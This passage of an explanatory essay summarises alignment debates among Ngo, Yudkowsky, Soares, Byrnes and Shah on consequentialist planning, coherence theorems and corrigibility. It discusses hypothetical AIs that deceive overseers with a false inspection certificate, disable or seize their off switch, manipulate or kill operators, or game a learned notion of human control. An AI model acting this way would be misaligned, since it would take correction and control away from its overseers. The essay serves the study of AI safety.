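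Ngo also imagined an AI that does experiments well for a few days but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to have a long memory. Yudkowsky recalled Transformer-XL, a language model that its developers trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and found could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase and said he would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one. The example shows that a system can exceed a limit in its training data, though it concerns only the length of a text.

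### The time machine

Yudkowsky said he came to his general notion of optimisation partly through an unpublished story about time travel. In the story, history has to be consistent, so a time loop can exist only if events inside it lead the traveller to go back and start it. Nobody plans the deaths of the people who built the time machine, but the loop kills them because they would not have let it run if they had lived.

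He later asked people to picture a paperclip maximiser in the same way, as a faulty time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. Suppose the machine is in a paperclip factory and can print one of two notes. If it prints "order more wire", the factory makes a million paperclips before the manager notices the fault and scraps the machine. If it prints a false certificate saying that it has passed inspection, the manager leaves it running and the factory makes three million. The machine prints the certificate only because that leads to more paperclips, without knowing that there is a manager or wanting to survive.

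Yudkowsky concluded that resistance to correction follows from facts about which outputs lead to more paperclips. He told Ngo that building nanomachines that kill the programmers would result in more paperclips, and that this is a fact about reality, not about the psychology of paperclip maximisers. This was also a reply to Ngo's claim on 5 September that people pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals that evolution gave them, and that an AI without these would be much safer. If Yudkowsky is right, removing the emotions makes little difference as long as the AI still chooses outputs by how well they work.

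A real AI can choose only among outputs it can find. Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence is much weaker than a time machine, which could in effect pick winning lottery tickets. But he argued that a superintelligence would not miss a strategy that people can see, so it could make at least as many paperclips as any plan we can think of would.

Ngo then asked why we should expect training to produce a powerful general search when other kinds of mind might score just as well. Yudkowsky said it depends on how hard the training optimises. He argued that a difficult task contains many smaller problems, and training will usually find one set of overlapping patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. This claim about training may well be true, but the time machine can't support it because it wasn't produced by training.

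### A planner for situations that do not exist

Ngo began his counterargument with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, which recognises objects without searching for a way to bring anything about. Yudkowsky largely agreed, adding that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't likewise be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces, writing them down for people to look at without carrying them out.

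Ngo returned to his earlier worry that a system rewarded when people like its plans may learn to please them instead of planning well. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would still be searching for a result, a person's approval. Even if developers avoided this problem and got plans that work, he said, each plan would still be a path to a chosen outcome, and asking for one that is not consequentialist is asking for "nonwet water". He also thought it mattered little that a person stood between the AI and the world, since a superintelligence's DNA sequences for nanomachines are no safer if someone retypes them into an email to the laboratory.

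Ngo next made the planner more specific. It receives a description of a situation and a goal, and it returns a plan for getting from one to the other. When the situation is hypothetical, the plan would achieve the goal if someone in that situation followed it, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. This makes it different from an agent that chooses what to write for the effect its words will have in the real world. In his written summary of 10 September, Ngo defined consequentialism as problem-solving skill plus the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. The planner has the skill but doesn't use it to choose actions in this way.

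Suppose someone asks the planner how the mayor of an imaginary town could get a bridge built within a year. The planner scores each plan by whether it would work for the mayor. The score doesn't depend on whether the operators read the plan, throw it away or cut the power halfway through, so a planner that really works as Ngo described would have no reason to stop them, whereas the coffee robot has an incentive to guard its off switch.

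Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent design, one that developers could sensibly set out to build, and said that it might be noticeably less dangerous on the margins. But he thought it would still be dangerous, for several reasons:

- Training might not produce it. Rewarding a system for plans about hypothetical situations doesn't guarantee a system that cares only about hypothetical situations, just as natural selection for fitness did not produce creatures that explicitly pursue fitness.
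- Its plans might do harm even if it did care only about hypothetical situations. Some outputs that would kill the operators in the imagined situation, or corrupt their thinking, might do the same to the people who read them in the real one.
- Feeding it the real situation makes it the dangerous system. Nobody has to change anything inside the planner or give it a new desire. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger had been in the structure of planning all along, and not in some inner property of caring about reality.

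Soares expected readers to object that writing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky said that they differ, but that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from a system that does both.

His point about the real situation is hard to avoid in practice, because people want help with real bridges. Giving the planner the real situation does not automatically give it a reason to resist its operators, since it still scores plans by whether they would work if someone followed them. But the planner and its off switch are now part of the world it is planning for. If a plan relies on asking the planner for more advice next month, it will work better if the planner is still running then, so the best plan may include stopping people from switching the planner off.

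Soares made a related argument in his notes of 12 September, about a plan that succeeds almost every time anyone uses it to found a Silicon Valley company. It would have to deal with competitors, perhaps with superhumanly good methods for analysing their psychology and putting pressure on their weak points. Soares considered such a plan frightening whoever or whatever wrote it, because, like the laser, it corrects for interference. He also counted an AI and a human who keep revising a plan together as carrying out a plan of this kind.

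Ngo's formula helps to tell whether an AI has a motive to resist its operators, but Soares was asking whether people can safely follow a plan that is good at overcoming obstacles. An AI might let its operators switch it off at any time and still give them a plan that they can't stop once it has started. That AI would meet the 2015 requirements on shutdown, but its operators would still have lost control.

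In the comments on Ngo and Yudkowsky's log, one reader accepted that somebody would eventually run a powerful planner unsafely, but did not see why asking for plans that succeed "conditional on them being executed" would fail. One reply was that developers have to turn the request into something a machine can score, and their version will leave out much of what they want. Another reader distinguished between the AI handing over a booby trap that looks like the plan its operators asked for and the AI breaking out of its confinement while still working on the plan. Ngo's design addresses the second accident if training produces the AI he describes. It offers less protection against the first, because people must still judge a plan they could not have written.

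### Ninety-nine per cent and one per cent

Ngo suggested limiting the harm a plan could contain by training the planner to give only a short, broad description, leaving little room for anything that worked against the person following it. He thought a plan's cooperative and adversarial parts could differ greatly in size, though he did not think they were different in kind or could be separated. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good part. He pointed out that he could easily write a program that prints an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world, which would be short and safe but useless. He said the danger comes from how hard the AI has to work to find a plan that people could not have found themselves.

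Ngo asked whether training could lead an AI somewhat beyond human ability to spend 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He meant these as rough categories for an observer, as one might divide human activity into moving around and thinking, and was not claiming that the AI itself would recognise them as separate activities.

Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought. If the design takes the equivalent of a thousand years of expert work, 1% of it is ten years of expert thought about how to kill the operators. Ngo, however, had spoken of manipulating people, not killing them. An AI that spends a little effort on making its report persuasive is a less serious problem,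 and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address how much of that people could tolerate.

Ngo wrote this up as a claim that no training regime could produce the 99% split. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant only the methods people will come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroys the world.

Ngo also suggested that researchers might in principle measure how much extra reward an AI that designs nanosystems would gain by starting to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. If the gain were small, he implied, training would do little to push the AI toward modelling people. Yudkowsky answered that humans developed nuclear power even though nuclear power stations had never helped their ancestors to have children. Selection for chipping flint and outwitting rivals had produced minds that could also do physics. Ngo thought this had happened only because genes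 pass on so little knowledge that each generation has to learn afresh, a constraint that neural networks don't share, and the two moved on without settling the question.

### Why the argument turned on pivotal acts

By this point, Ngo was wondering how much of their disagreement came from imagining AIs of different strengths. He was talking about systems just capable enough to do research that people cannot, while Yudkowsky was thinking about what an AI must be able to do to save the world. Yudkowsky expected that only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it was built. One of them would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a destructive version, which he called a pivotal act. His example was building self-replicating nanosystems that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He stressed that this was not his actual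 plan, only an illustration of how much power such an act requires.

Ngo's candidate was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than designing nanosystems, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He also could not think of any other act within reach of a mind barely smarter than a human, and said that if there were one, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it. Ngo then suggested that AI could help monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint one without fear of secret rivals, or could produce evidence of the danger strong enough to make leaders halt progress. Yudkowsky replied that the monitoring was either politically impossible or too weak to work, and that sufficiently compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation.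 Ngo did not press the point because he thought they both had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics.

How reassuring Ngo's planner is depends on who is right about how powerful it must be. If a modest system is enough, people may be able to keep it short-sighted and correctable while it helps them. If only a very strong one will do, they need corrigibility in the kind of system where Yudkowsky thinks it is hardest to get. A better theory of planning would not settle how much power is needed.

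Both conceded a good deal along the way:

- Yudkowsky accepted that developers might build an AI that is superhuman at formal proofs without being agentic. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A shallow system that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns might manage it, he said, and he would drop everything else for a pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. He knew of none.
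- He agreed that an AI that only analyses data it had no part in collecting would be less dangerous than one that plans experiments.
- He agreed that existing systems beat people at quite a few tasks without a search general enough to attempt a takeover. On whether someone could build an AI that is good only at nanosystems, he said "Perhaps, but not by default", and he was not sure that he could explain how he knew.
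- Ngo agreed that, in the limit of advanced capability, one can say little about how an AI does its work and has to reason mainly from the work itself. In his summary he allowed that Yudkowsky's picture may hold as intelligence keeps increasing, but he thought the earliest systems above human level mattered most, and people show how far a capable mind can depart from it.

Yudkowsky thought such departures already begin to fade among the smartest people. His example was the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility functions and used his intelligence outside science too. A commenter on the log objected that von Neumann ate to excess, drove recklessly and reportedly wrecked about one car a year, yet was terrified of dying. One man's life proves little, but on this evidence von Neumann looks more like Ngo's idea of an early AI than Yudkowsky's.

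### The charge about abstraction

Near the end of the session on 8 September, Ngo said that Yudkowsky deferred too much to "one very high-level abstraction" in his claims about consequentialism. He thought Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake years earlier about recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could improve its own design and each improved version could make further improvements. Yudkowsky replied that this might be how it feels not to understand an abstraction. Soares suspected that Ngo's objection was an important part of the disagreement and proposed that they start with it next time.

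Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it on 14 September. Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. He said his arguments about self-improvement had been sound for their own subject, but he had failed to consider that AI might first advance in a more boring way, through developers using far more computing power. Ngo answered that the argument had also relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make the abstraction much less relevant, and that this premise made the argument wrong. Yudkowsky said "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

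Ngo then applied the same reasoning to consequentialism. He argued that the case for extinction from consequentialism needs a similar premise, and that another surprising development in AI would make that premise harder to believe, even if nobody can predict what the development will be. Yudkowsky thought he had already allowed for this. He had always said that people should prepare for an unexpected "miracle", though he put the chance of being saved by one below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of it. Ngo had thought "miracle" meant something with negligible probability. After they cleared this up, he was much less sure how far they disagreed about how AI thinks.

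Ngo's general point is fair, but Yudkowsky objected that knowing the world is messier than a theory tells you little unless you can say which way the mess should shift your expectations. Ngo thought it should shift them away from the theory's conclusions. Yet AI had advanced faster than Hanson expected, by a route that Yudkowsky had not stressed. In that case the theory had proved less relevant, but the forecast was no more comforting.

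Soares suggested that Ngo's hopes lay in a period of "half-capable" systems, stronger than pattern-memorisers but not yet capable of laser-like planning. People could use that time to learn practical alignment, and perhaps to save the world. Yudkowsky did not claim that his theory ruled out such a period, but he did not expect one to last. He thought, for example, that no one could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cellular level and put them on a plate without the world ending. There might be a safe way to do it, but he expected the dangerous way to come first. At the end of the session, Ngo said that he had not yet changed his mind much but might after more thought.

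On 25 September, Ngo wrote that he expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still falling far short of general intelligence. He thought memorising patterns and understanding lay on a continuum, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to grasp what they have in common. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so his view got less credit for fitting them.

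Ngo also made his case for the planner using the example of an AI trained only to answer questions. He compared it to a chimpanzee, whose intelligence is fairly general but hard to apply to science because evolution did not shape it for that. He argued that an AI that answers questions as well as a person would have similar trouble influencing the world. Beth Barnes, another researcher who commented on the document, was unconvinced because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Yudkowsky repeated that an AI that only writes plans becomes an agent once somebody connects its output to a motor, and asked what restricted set of questions an AI could answer to save the world.

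Yudkowsky conceded some points, but not about AI planners. In October, after Carl Shulman pointed out that the world's advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, Yudkowsky accepted that controlling them might take less international effort than he had thought. When he and Ngo returned to GPT-3 in a later log, he called its abilities "some evidence" for a view close to Paul Christiano's.

Ngo ended his document by saying that he thought the risk from AI was higher than he had believed before the debate, because the effort governments would have to make looked too great to justify his initial optimism. He had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected.

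## Byrnes's reply on coherence and preferences about more than outcomes

Before the 8 September session ended, Ngo asked how far the dangerous properties of consequentialists depend on reasoning explicitly about utility functions and the laws of rationality. Yudkowsky answered that such reasoning comes late. A mind starts developing in the same direction much earlier, when its tasks become hard enough that the parts of its thinking have to stop interfering with each other. He thought this development could begin in many ways but had only one endpoint, an agent that chooses as though it were maximising a utility function. Steven Byrnes accepted much of this in his reply that December, but he asked why such an agent could not also care about staying correctable.

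### Five apples become four

Yudkowsky gave Ngo the example of someone who pays five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Each deal may look reasonable on the day, but together they turn five apples into four, and the trader loses another apple each time the cycle repeats.

The trader loses because it has no settled price for an orange. Giving five apples for two oranges makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 2.5 apples, but giving two oranges for four apples makes sense only if an orange is worth at most 2. A trader who always values an orange at 2.2 apples turns down both deals, because two oranges are then worth 4.4 apples, which is less than five and more than four. To be safe from every loop of this kind, a trader needs one consistent set of prices, which is already a simple utility function.

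Yudkowsky argued that if developers reward a system for the fruit it holds on Friday, training will discourage the loop, whichever parts of the system produce it. Nobody has to write a utility function into the system. Each correction makes a few small pieces of it agree better with the rest, until the whole behaves roughly as though one set of values guided it. He called this an imperfect "shadow" of utility, an exact mathematical structure, and said that about a dozen mathematical results point to that structure, although people have occasionally looked for alternatives.

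Yudkowsky compared it to arithmetic. Someone who does a long calculation correctly reaches a true statement about the numbers by following the rules at each step, without checking each line against all the infinitely many numbers. He complained that people responded by citing a theorem that needs infinitely many choices to identify a unique utility function, and concluding that the theorem is irrelevant to agents that make only finitely many. He thought this was the same sort of mistake as denying that a person can reason about numbers without surveying all of them.

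### What a coherence theorem assumes

The best-known coherence theorem is one that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
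- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

It follows that every outcome can be given a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The fruit trader breaks transitivity because it prefers two oranges to five apples and four apples to two oranges, yet presumably prefers five apples to four.

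Losses like the trader's are the usual reason for accepting such assumptions. Shah's 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* describes an agent that departs from the theory as following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. If the agent cares about fruit, refusing every deal dominates trading around the fruit loop.

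Shah based his argument on that proviso. The four assumptions don't restrict what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be the fruit the trader holds on Friday, or the whole history of the week, including every deal and the order in which they happened.

Any agent's behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to histories in which the agent does exactly what it did and 0 to all others. If the fruit trader's utility is 1 for a week containing its three deals and 0 for any other week, it gets 1 for losing an apple and 0 for keeping it. A machine that only wiggles its arm also maximises a function of this kind. Since plenty of behaviour pursues no goal in the ordinary sense, the coherence theorems alone can't show that a capable agent will pursue outcomes.

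Others accepted Shah's logic but doubted that it settled much. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research group AI Impacts, grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that the arguments still show a pressure on agents towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't strictly imply that behaviour.

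Yudkowsky's fruit example includes a training process that rewards results, which the theorem does not. If developers score agents on the fruit they have on Friday, they will train away the agent that loves its three deals as well as the one that is merely confused. This is a good reason to expect AIs to care about outcomes, since developers mostly want outcomes from them. It is a weaker reason to expect AIs to care about nothing else, because developers can also score how an AI got the fruit. Byrnes's proposal starts from the possibility that an AI could care about both.

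### The customer who likes to watch the waiter run

Byrnes begins *Consequentialism & corrigibility* with an example from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on coherence. A restaurant customer will pay a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, and another cent to swap back. After a hundred swaps he has spent a dollar and has the same pizza. Yudkowsky treats this as self-defeating, but Byrnes points out that this holds only if the customer's preferences are about which pizza he ends up with. If he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back, he got something he wanted for his dollar.

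Byrnes uses the example to distinguish two kinds of preference. Preferences about future states rank courses of action by the state of the world after they end, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He first called the second kind "preferences over trajectories" but dropped the phrase because it confused readers.

Byrnes suspected that preferences purely about future states are fundamentally at odds with corrigibility, in the narrow sense of MIRI's 2015 paper, because our ability to turn off an AI whenever we want has to hold the whole time. But he agreed with Yudkowsky's criticism of people who think developers can build an AGI with no preferences about the distant future. He wanted an agent with preferences about both future states and other things, and noted that people have both and still invented rocket engines.

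Byrnes sketches a corrigible paperclip maximiser that considers many possible plans. It judges how well each plan matches the ideas "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two judgements, perhaps by a weighted average or something more complicated, and picks a plan that does well on both.

### A coffee robot that also wants to stay correctable

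The coffee robot did better by disabling its off switch. That can change if the robot also has a control score, which is 1 for a plan that leaves people able to stop the robot and 0 otherwise, and chooses the plan with the highest average of its two scores.

Byrnes stressed that a preference for "the humans will remain in control" differs from one for "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", because an AI could satisfy the second by taking power from people now and returning it much later. The table compares the two wordings for three plans.

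| Plan | Coffee score | Average if people must keep control throughout | Average if people need only have control at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the switch for good | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Disable the switch, then restore it after the delivery | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.995 |

A robot that must keep people in control throughout leaves the switch alone, but one that cares only about the final outcome disables the switch while it works and reconnects it afterwards. The first robot does not need to value control as highly as coffee to leave the switch alone. With these numbers, control only has to make up more than about 8% of the total.

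The 2015 formula gave the robot a reason not to replace the worn relay, but under this design it makes the repair. Replacing the relay lowers its coffee score by 0.001, so it can expect 0.899 for coffee and 1 for control, an average of 0.9495. If it leaves the relay broken, nobody can stop it, so it is sure to deliver the coffee, but it scores 0 for control and averages 0.5. Byrnes expected that an AI would likewise reject plans to make itself incorrigible or build an incorrigible successor, because people would lose control.

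He admitted that this answer is incomplete because an AI might do such things by accident or without thinking. He also raised two larger difficulties. One is how the AI learns an idea like "the humans will remain in control", and what it does in situations so strange that the idea stops making sense. He thought it might learn the idea from books and videos, as people do, and then rate plans lower if they lead to such situations or ask a person about them. He called this a very important, hard and open question, and said he would not bet his life that this idea is the right one. He suggested adding others, such as "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended".

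The other problem is competition. An AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about people staying in control. Byrnes thought this was inherent in the situation rather than a flaw in the design, since any AI with scruples is at some disadvantage against one that can, for example, strip the oxygen from the air to stop its machines from rusting. But he added that making the learned ideas reliable might require further precautions, such as people checking the AI's work, which could increase the disadvantage.

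This is a serious concern for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of pivotal acts, which leaves developers little room for a handicap. Byrnes did not quantify the handicap, but he claimed that his AI could still invent technologies and do original alignment research, the abilities he cared about.

### What MIRI had already tried

Byrnes had assumed that MIRI's earlier attempts to write a corrigible utility function considered only future states. Under *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the commenter ADifferentAnonymous pointed out that the utility function in the 2015 paper covers the agent's first action, what it then observes, and its next action, the complete history of that three-step model. MIRI had therefore already looked beyond final states without finding a satisfactory formula. Byrnes conceded the point and added a note to the post.

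Byrnes kept his wider reading of Yudkowsky and Soares. He inferred from their writing that they expected powerful AGIs to care purely about the long term and had not pictured a mixed agent that is only modestly weaker, though he said he had not asked them. A later commenter who sided with MIRI thought he was wrong. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky's utility functions apply to whole worlds, including their histories, and "the human remains in control" is simply a preference that the human be in control at every future moment.

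If the commenter is right, the control preference fits inside Yudkowsky's framework, and Byrnes has not found a kind of preference that MIRI overlooked. This would weaken his explanation of why MIRI failed. It would also mean that the framework does not, in principle, rule out an agent that wants to stay correctable, so the only difficulty would be specifying what the agent should want.

Other readers questioned whether the distinction between states and histories is valid. One noted that a state contains records of the past. If the coffee robot cared only about what its logbook showed at midnight, and the logbook accurately recorded whether the switch had worked all day, the robot would care about the whole day. Byrnes answered that it depends on whether the robot can tamper with the logbook. If it can, it will disable the switch and edit the entry, like any agent that pursues an end result.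 If it can't, the logbook is just a way of giving it a preference about the whole day.

Preferences about histories are not safe as a class either. One commenter cited the researcher Alex Turner as finding that they lead to even more power-seeking than preferences about states. Byrnes's wider category allows for corrigibility, but also for a vast number of preferences that nobody wants an AI to have, and it gives no reason to think that training will produce the right one.

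### Whether the control preference survives a stronger search

Several commenters thought that the preference for human control would not work. One argued that it concerns what would happen if people wanted something else, rather than what actually happens. For example, a robot that wants every press of its off switch to be followed by a halt is perfectly satisfied if nobody presses the switch, so it has a reason to make sure that nobody wants to. Byrnes replied that the idea he had in mind did involve causes and hypothetical cases, and also referred to the AI itself. That makes it a better target but harder to specify.

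Another objection was that the part of the AI that makes effective plans will also plan to fool the recognizer. In the coffee example, suppose the robot thinks of sending the person at the switch to an early lunch. The switch still works, so the robot, using its learned idea of control, might score this plan 0.95 for control when its makers would have scored it 0. With a coffee score of 0.99, the plan averages 0.97, which beats the 0.95 for leaving things alone. Multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them doesn't help, since that gives about 0.94 for the lunch plan and 0.90 for leaving things alone. Under either rule, any plan with a coffee score of 0.99 beats leaving things alone if the robot's control score for it is above about 0.91. A robot that looks at ten million plans will probably find one like this, though a robot that looks at only ten may not.

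Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. The idea of saving the rainforest is in her own head, but she doesn't want to fool herself about it, so she would refuse a machine that would make her falsely believe the forest was safe. However, her colleague Ahmed may mean something slightly different by "saving the rainforest". They might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count, and one might then act in a way that the other strongly opposes. Byrnes accepted that this is a real problem and said it was the same one he had raised about strange situations.

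His reply answers the charge of deliberate trickery, because an AI that really wants people to stay in control has no reason to deceive itself about whether they are. But it doesn't resolve the worry about honest mistakes, which a stronger search makes more likely by finding more plans on which the AI's idea of control differs from its makers' idea.

A large enough gain in paperclips can also outweigh the preference for human control. Suppose an AI gets one point per million paperclips and ten points if people stay in control. If it can make 5 million with people in control and 8 million without them, it scores 15 or 8 and leaves them in control. Once it can make ten times as many, it scores 60 with them and 80 without them, so it takes control. A cap on the paperclip score would prevent this, but the AI would stop trying once it reached the cap. Byrnes left open how the two judgements should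 combine, so this is an objection to a fixed bonus and not to his proposal as a whole.

The commenter who took MIRI's side pressed these points in an exchange some years after the post appeared. They argued that strong enough optimisation gets around any constraint outside the AI's objective. Byrnes's control preference is part of the objective, but the commenter expected the combined score to have high points that nobody wants, and thought that a pivotal act needs a search powerful enough to reach them. They also asked how the AI's grasp of helpfulness would keep up as the AI grew smarter, since an AI refining a sloppy idea of corrigibility might damage that idea while working out a new one.

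The commenter also connected this to money pumps. If the AI's idea of control is inconsistent, the part of the AI that pursues outcomes may exploit the inconsistency, much as a dealer exploits the fruit trader. For example, a robot might move its off switch from the wall to a drawer, later lock the drawer for safety, and later still take charge of the key. If it judges each step to be about as good as the one before, it ends up holding the only key to its off switch without having chosen to take control.

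Byrnes replied that an idea can be fuzzy without being inconsistent, and that people act on fuzzy ideas such as "going to the football game" all the time. He objected to describing a preference as being optimised, as if this happened by itself. He said that a particular agent does the optimising, only as hard as it wants to and by methods it is willing to use. The commenter wanted him to write the preference down mathematically and test it in a toy world. Byrnes said that nobody knows how to do this, and that he would not publish the answer if he had it because he feared it would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

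Byrnes's position fell between two others. He thought Yudkowsky expected powerful AIs to care only about future states. A commenter thought that an AI with no external world to optimise would be corrigible almost by default, and Byrnes thought Ngo might share this view. Byrnes rejected it for Yudkowsky's reason, that such AIs would be too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Another commenter, who had written papers on indifference methods, considered the problem of making those methods work largely solved and thought Yudkowsky had limited his own options by dismissing every AGI that isn't a pure consequentialist.

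None of these replies showed that an agent can't hold both kinds of preference, which is the argument Byrnes had asked for. He told his later critic that the post was never a plan. He compared it to refuting someone's claim that a certain strategy can't possibly prove the Riemann hypothesis, which one can do without knowing how to carry out the strategy. The critic agreed that the proposal was not obviously unworkable, but counted MIRI's failure to find a concrete description of corrigibility as significant evidence against it. By then Byrnes too had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research.

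## Shah's summary of the debate and his exchange with Yudkowsky

Byrnes had inferred Yudkowsky's view from his writing, but Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, could ask him directly. On 6 November 2021, Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of their debate and asked whether he had misrepresented either of them. In the last log of MIRI's series, published in February 2022, Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce the draft, the corrections and the conversations that grew out of it.

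### The draft and its corrections

In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act requires consequentialist reasoning, and that developers who select for impressive results will eventually get systems that reason this way. But this selection does not determine which goals the systems' plans serve, and since survival and power help with most goals, the result is likely to be a catastrophe.

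Yudkowsky objected to the label "main argument", as he had in his preface to the debate. Shah had also written that catastrophe would follow "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed". Yudkowsky did not want to rule out other solutions, and suggested saying that people should expect catastrophe "by default". Shah replied that some claim about goals seemed crucial to the argument, and asked how Yudkowsky would put it. Shah got no answer by email, and a week later he was still asking why a capable AI would have a bad goal.

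The draft listed five points from Ngo. One, which had barely come up in the debate, was that countries and companies might coordinate to avoid the riskiest systems. The table shows what happened to the other four.

| Ngo's proposal, as Shah put it | Yudkowsky's answer, as Shah put it | Yudkowsky's correction |
|---|---|---|
| People save the world with narrow AI, for example AI that does better alignment research | Plausible but unlikely, because shallow heuristics probably won't get that far | Not plausible, because work that powerful is dangerous however the AI does it |
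| A general AI states plans without carrying them out | An improvement, but a small one, because the plan itself is risky | No significant improvement if the plans are strong enough to save the world |
| A consequentialist AI reasons under constraints that reduce the risk | Possible but difficult, because this tends to weaken the reasoning, and the first AGI probably won't be like that | None |
| An AI plans well towards ends that concern the plans themselves, such as corrigibility or deference to a user | The same answer | None |

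Yudkowsky let the answer for the last two proposals stand, though it leaves out his claim that corrigibility is anti-natural. That claim came up only in his conversation with Shah.

Ngo also corrected the summary. He had meant everything short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including a general AI that just answers questions, rather than only narrow systems. He also rejected Shah's attribution to him of the claim that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, since plenty of people would be willing to use it destructively.

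In the opinion he attached to the draft, Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning and that this is frightening. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky for two reasons. He thought Ngo's proposals might work up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act, even if they eventually failed. For instance, if an AI only states plans, a plan that kills everyone has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realize what it will do. He also thought there was a fair chance that the reasoning would be aimed at a good enough goal without much effort by the developers.

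### AI that helps people inspect AI

Yudkowsky opened the conversation that day by asking how, concretely, a safely narrow AI would help with alignment research. He thought optimists relied on vagueness, because they pictured their helpful AI handing over recipes for nanotechnology when they were asked how powerful it was, but giving a mathematician a hint when they were asked how safe it was.

Shah gave three examples of what an AI assistant could do. It could give the parts of a neural network understandable names, or rewrite the network as a program that people can read. It could also search for inputs that make another AI do something people would rate as bad, and developers could then train on those inputs. He thought these assistants would need to know a great deal about how a network's activity relates to human concepts, but would not need to be very general or consequentialist.

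Yudkowsky said he had thought of many such ideas himself and expected about one in twenty to work. Even if one did, he said, people would have better evidence that their system was planning to kill them but no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that his own third example does change the system. Yudkowsky grouped it with other clever training tricks. He said such tricks had always been the plan, and he expected them to be insufficient. Shah attributed their remaining disagreement to different views of how hard alignment is. Soares was not convinced that Shah had identified the problems that Yudkowsky thought such tools did not address.

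### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Shah then asked why developers couldn't train an AI on human judgements of the right thing to do in a wide range of situations. In his example, the AI replies to a message that a user might have received, and the user rates the reply. Shah and Yudkowsky assumed that the AI was too weak to do damage or fool the people rating it.

Yudkowsky answered that any task big enough to save the world lies far outside that training, and that by then the AI's thoughts will also be unlike the ones the training shaped. He accepted that some things carry over, since people evolved on the savannah and have worked in the vacuum of space, but he wrote, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail."

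Asked why he expected this so strongly, Yudkowsky referred Shah to Soares's laser and to MIRI's failed attempts at the shutdown problem. Shah had read both and thought they treated corrigibility as something imposed "from the outside" on a system that already had another goal, whereas he was interested in a system whose goal was itself corrigible. He saw no particular reason to expect the training scheme to work and no great reason to expect it to fail. He would not have been very surprised if what people want was natural enough for an AI to learn from the safe tasks alone.

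A week later Shah asked for a more detailed story of what the AI would be forced to learn, and why it wouldn't learn something simpler and safer. Yudkowsky used the example of MuZero, a program that learns games and plans its moves. He said that if it were scaled up far enough, it would remove people from its path for the same reason that it stomps on a Goomba, a creature that gets in the player's way in *Super Mario Bros*. Training in a weak environment might add patches against stomping, and the question was how those patches would fail once people were the obstacle. Shah agreed, provided the AI had a misaligned goal, and asked which goal that would be. Yudkowsky said nobody could guess it in advance, any more than someone who knew only about genetic fitness could have predicted human beings. He offered to invent some "weird false specifics", but Shah didn't expect them to change his mind.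 Yudkowsky had some hope that experiments would help. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was trying to teach a model to recognise non-violent text, and he thought the results might show what such a model had actually learned.

### An agent that asks what people want

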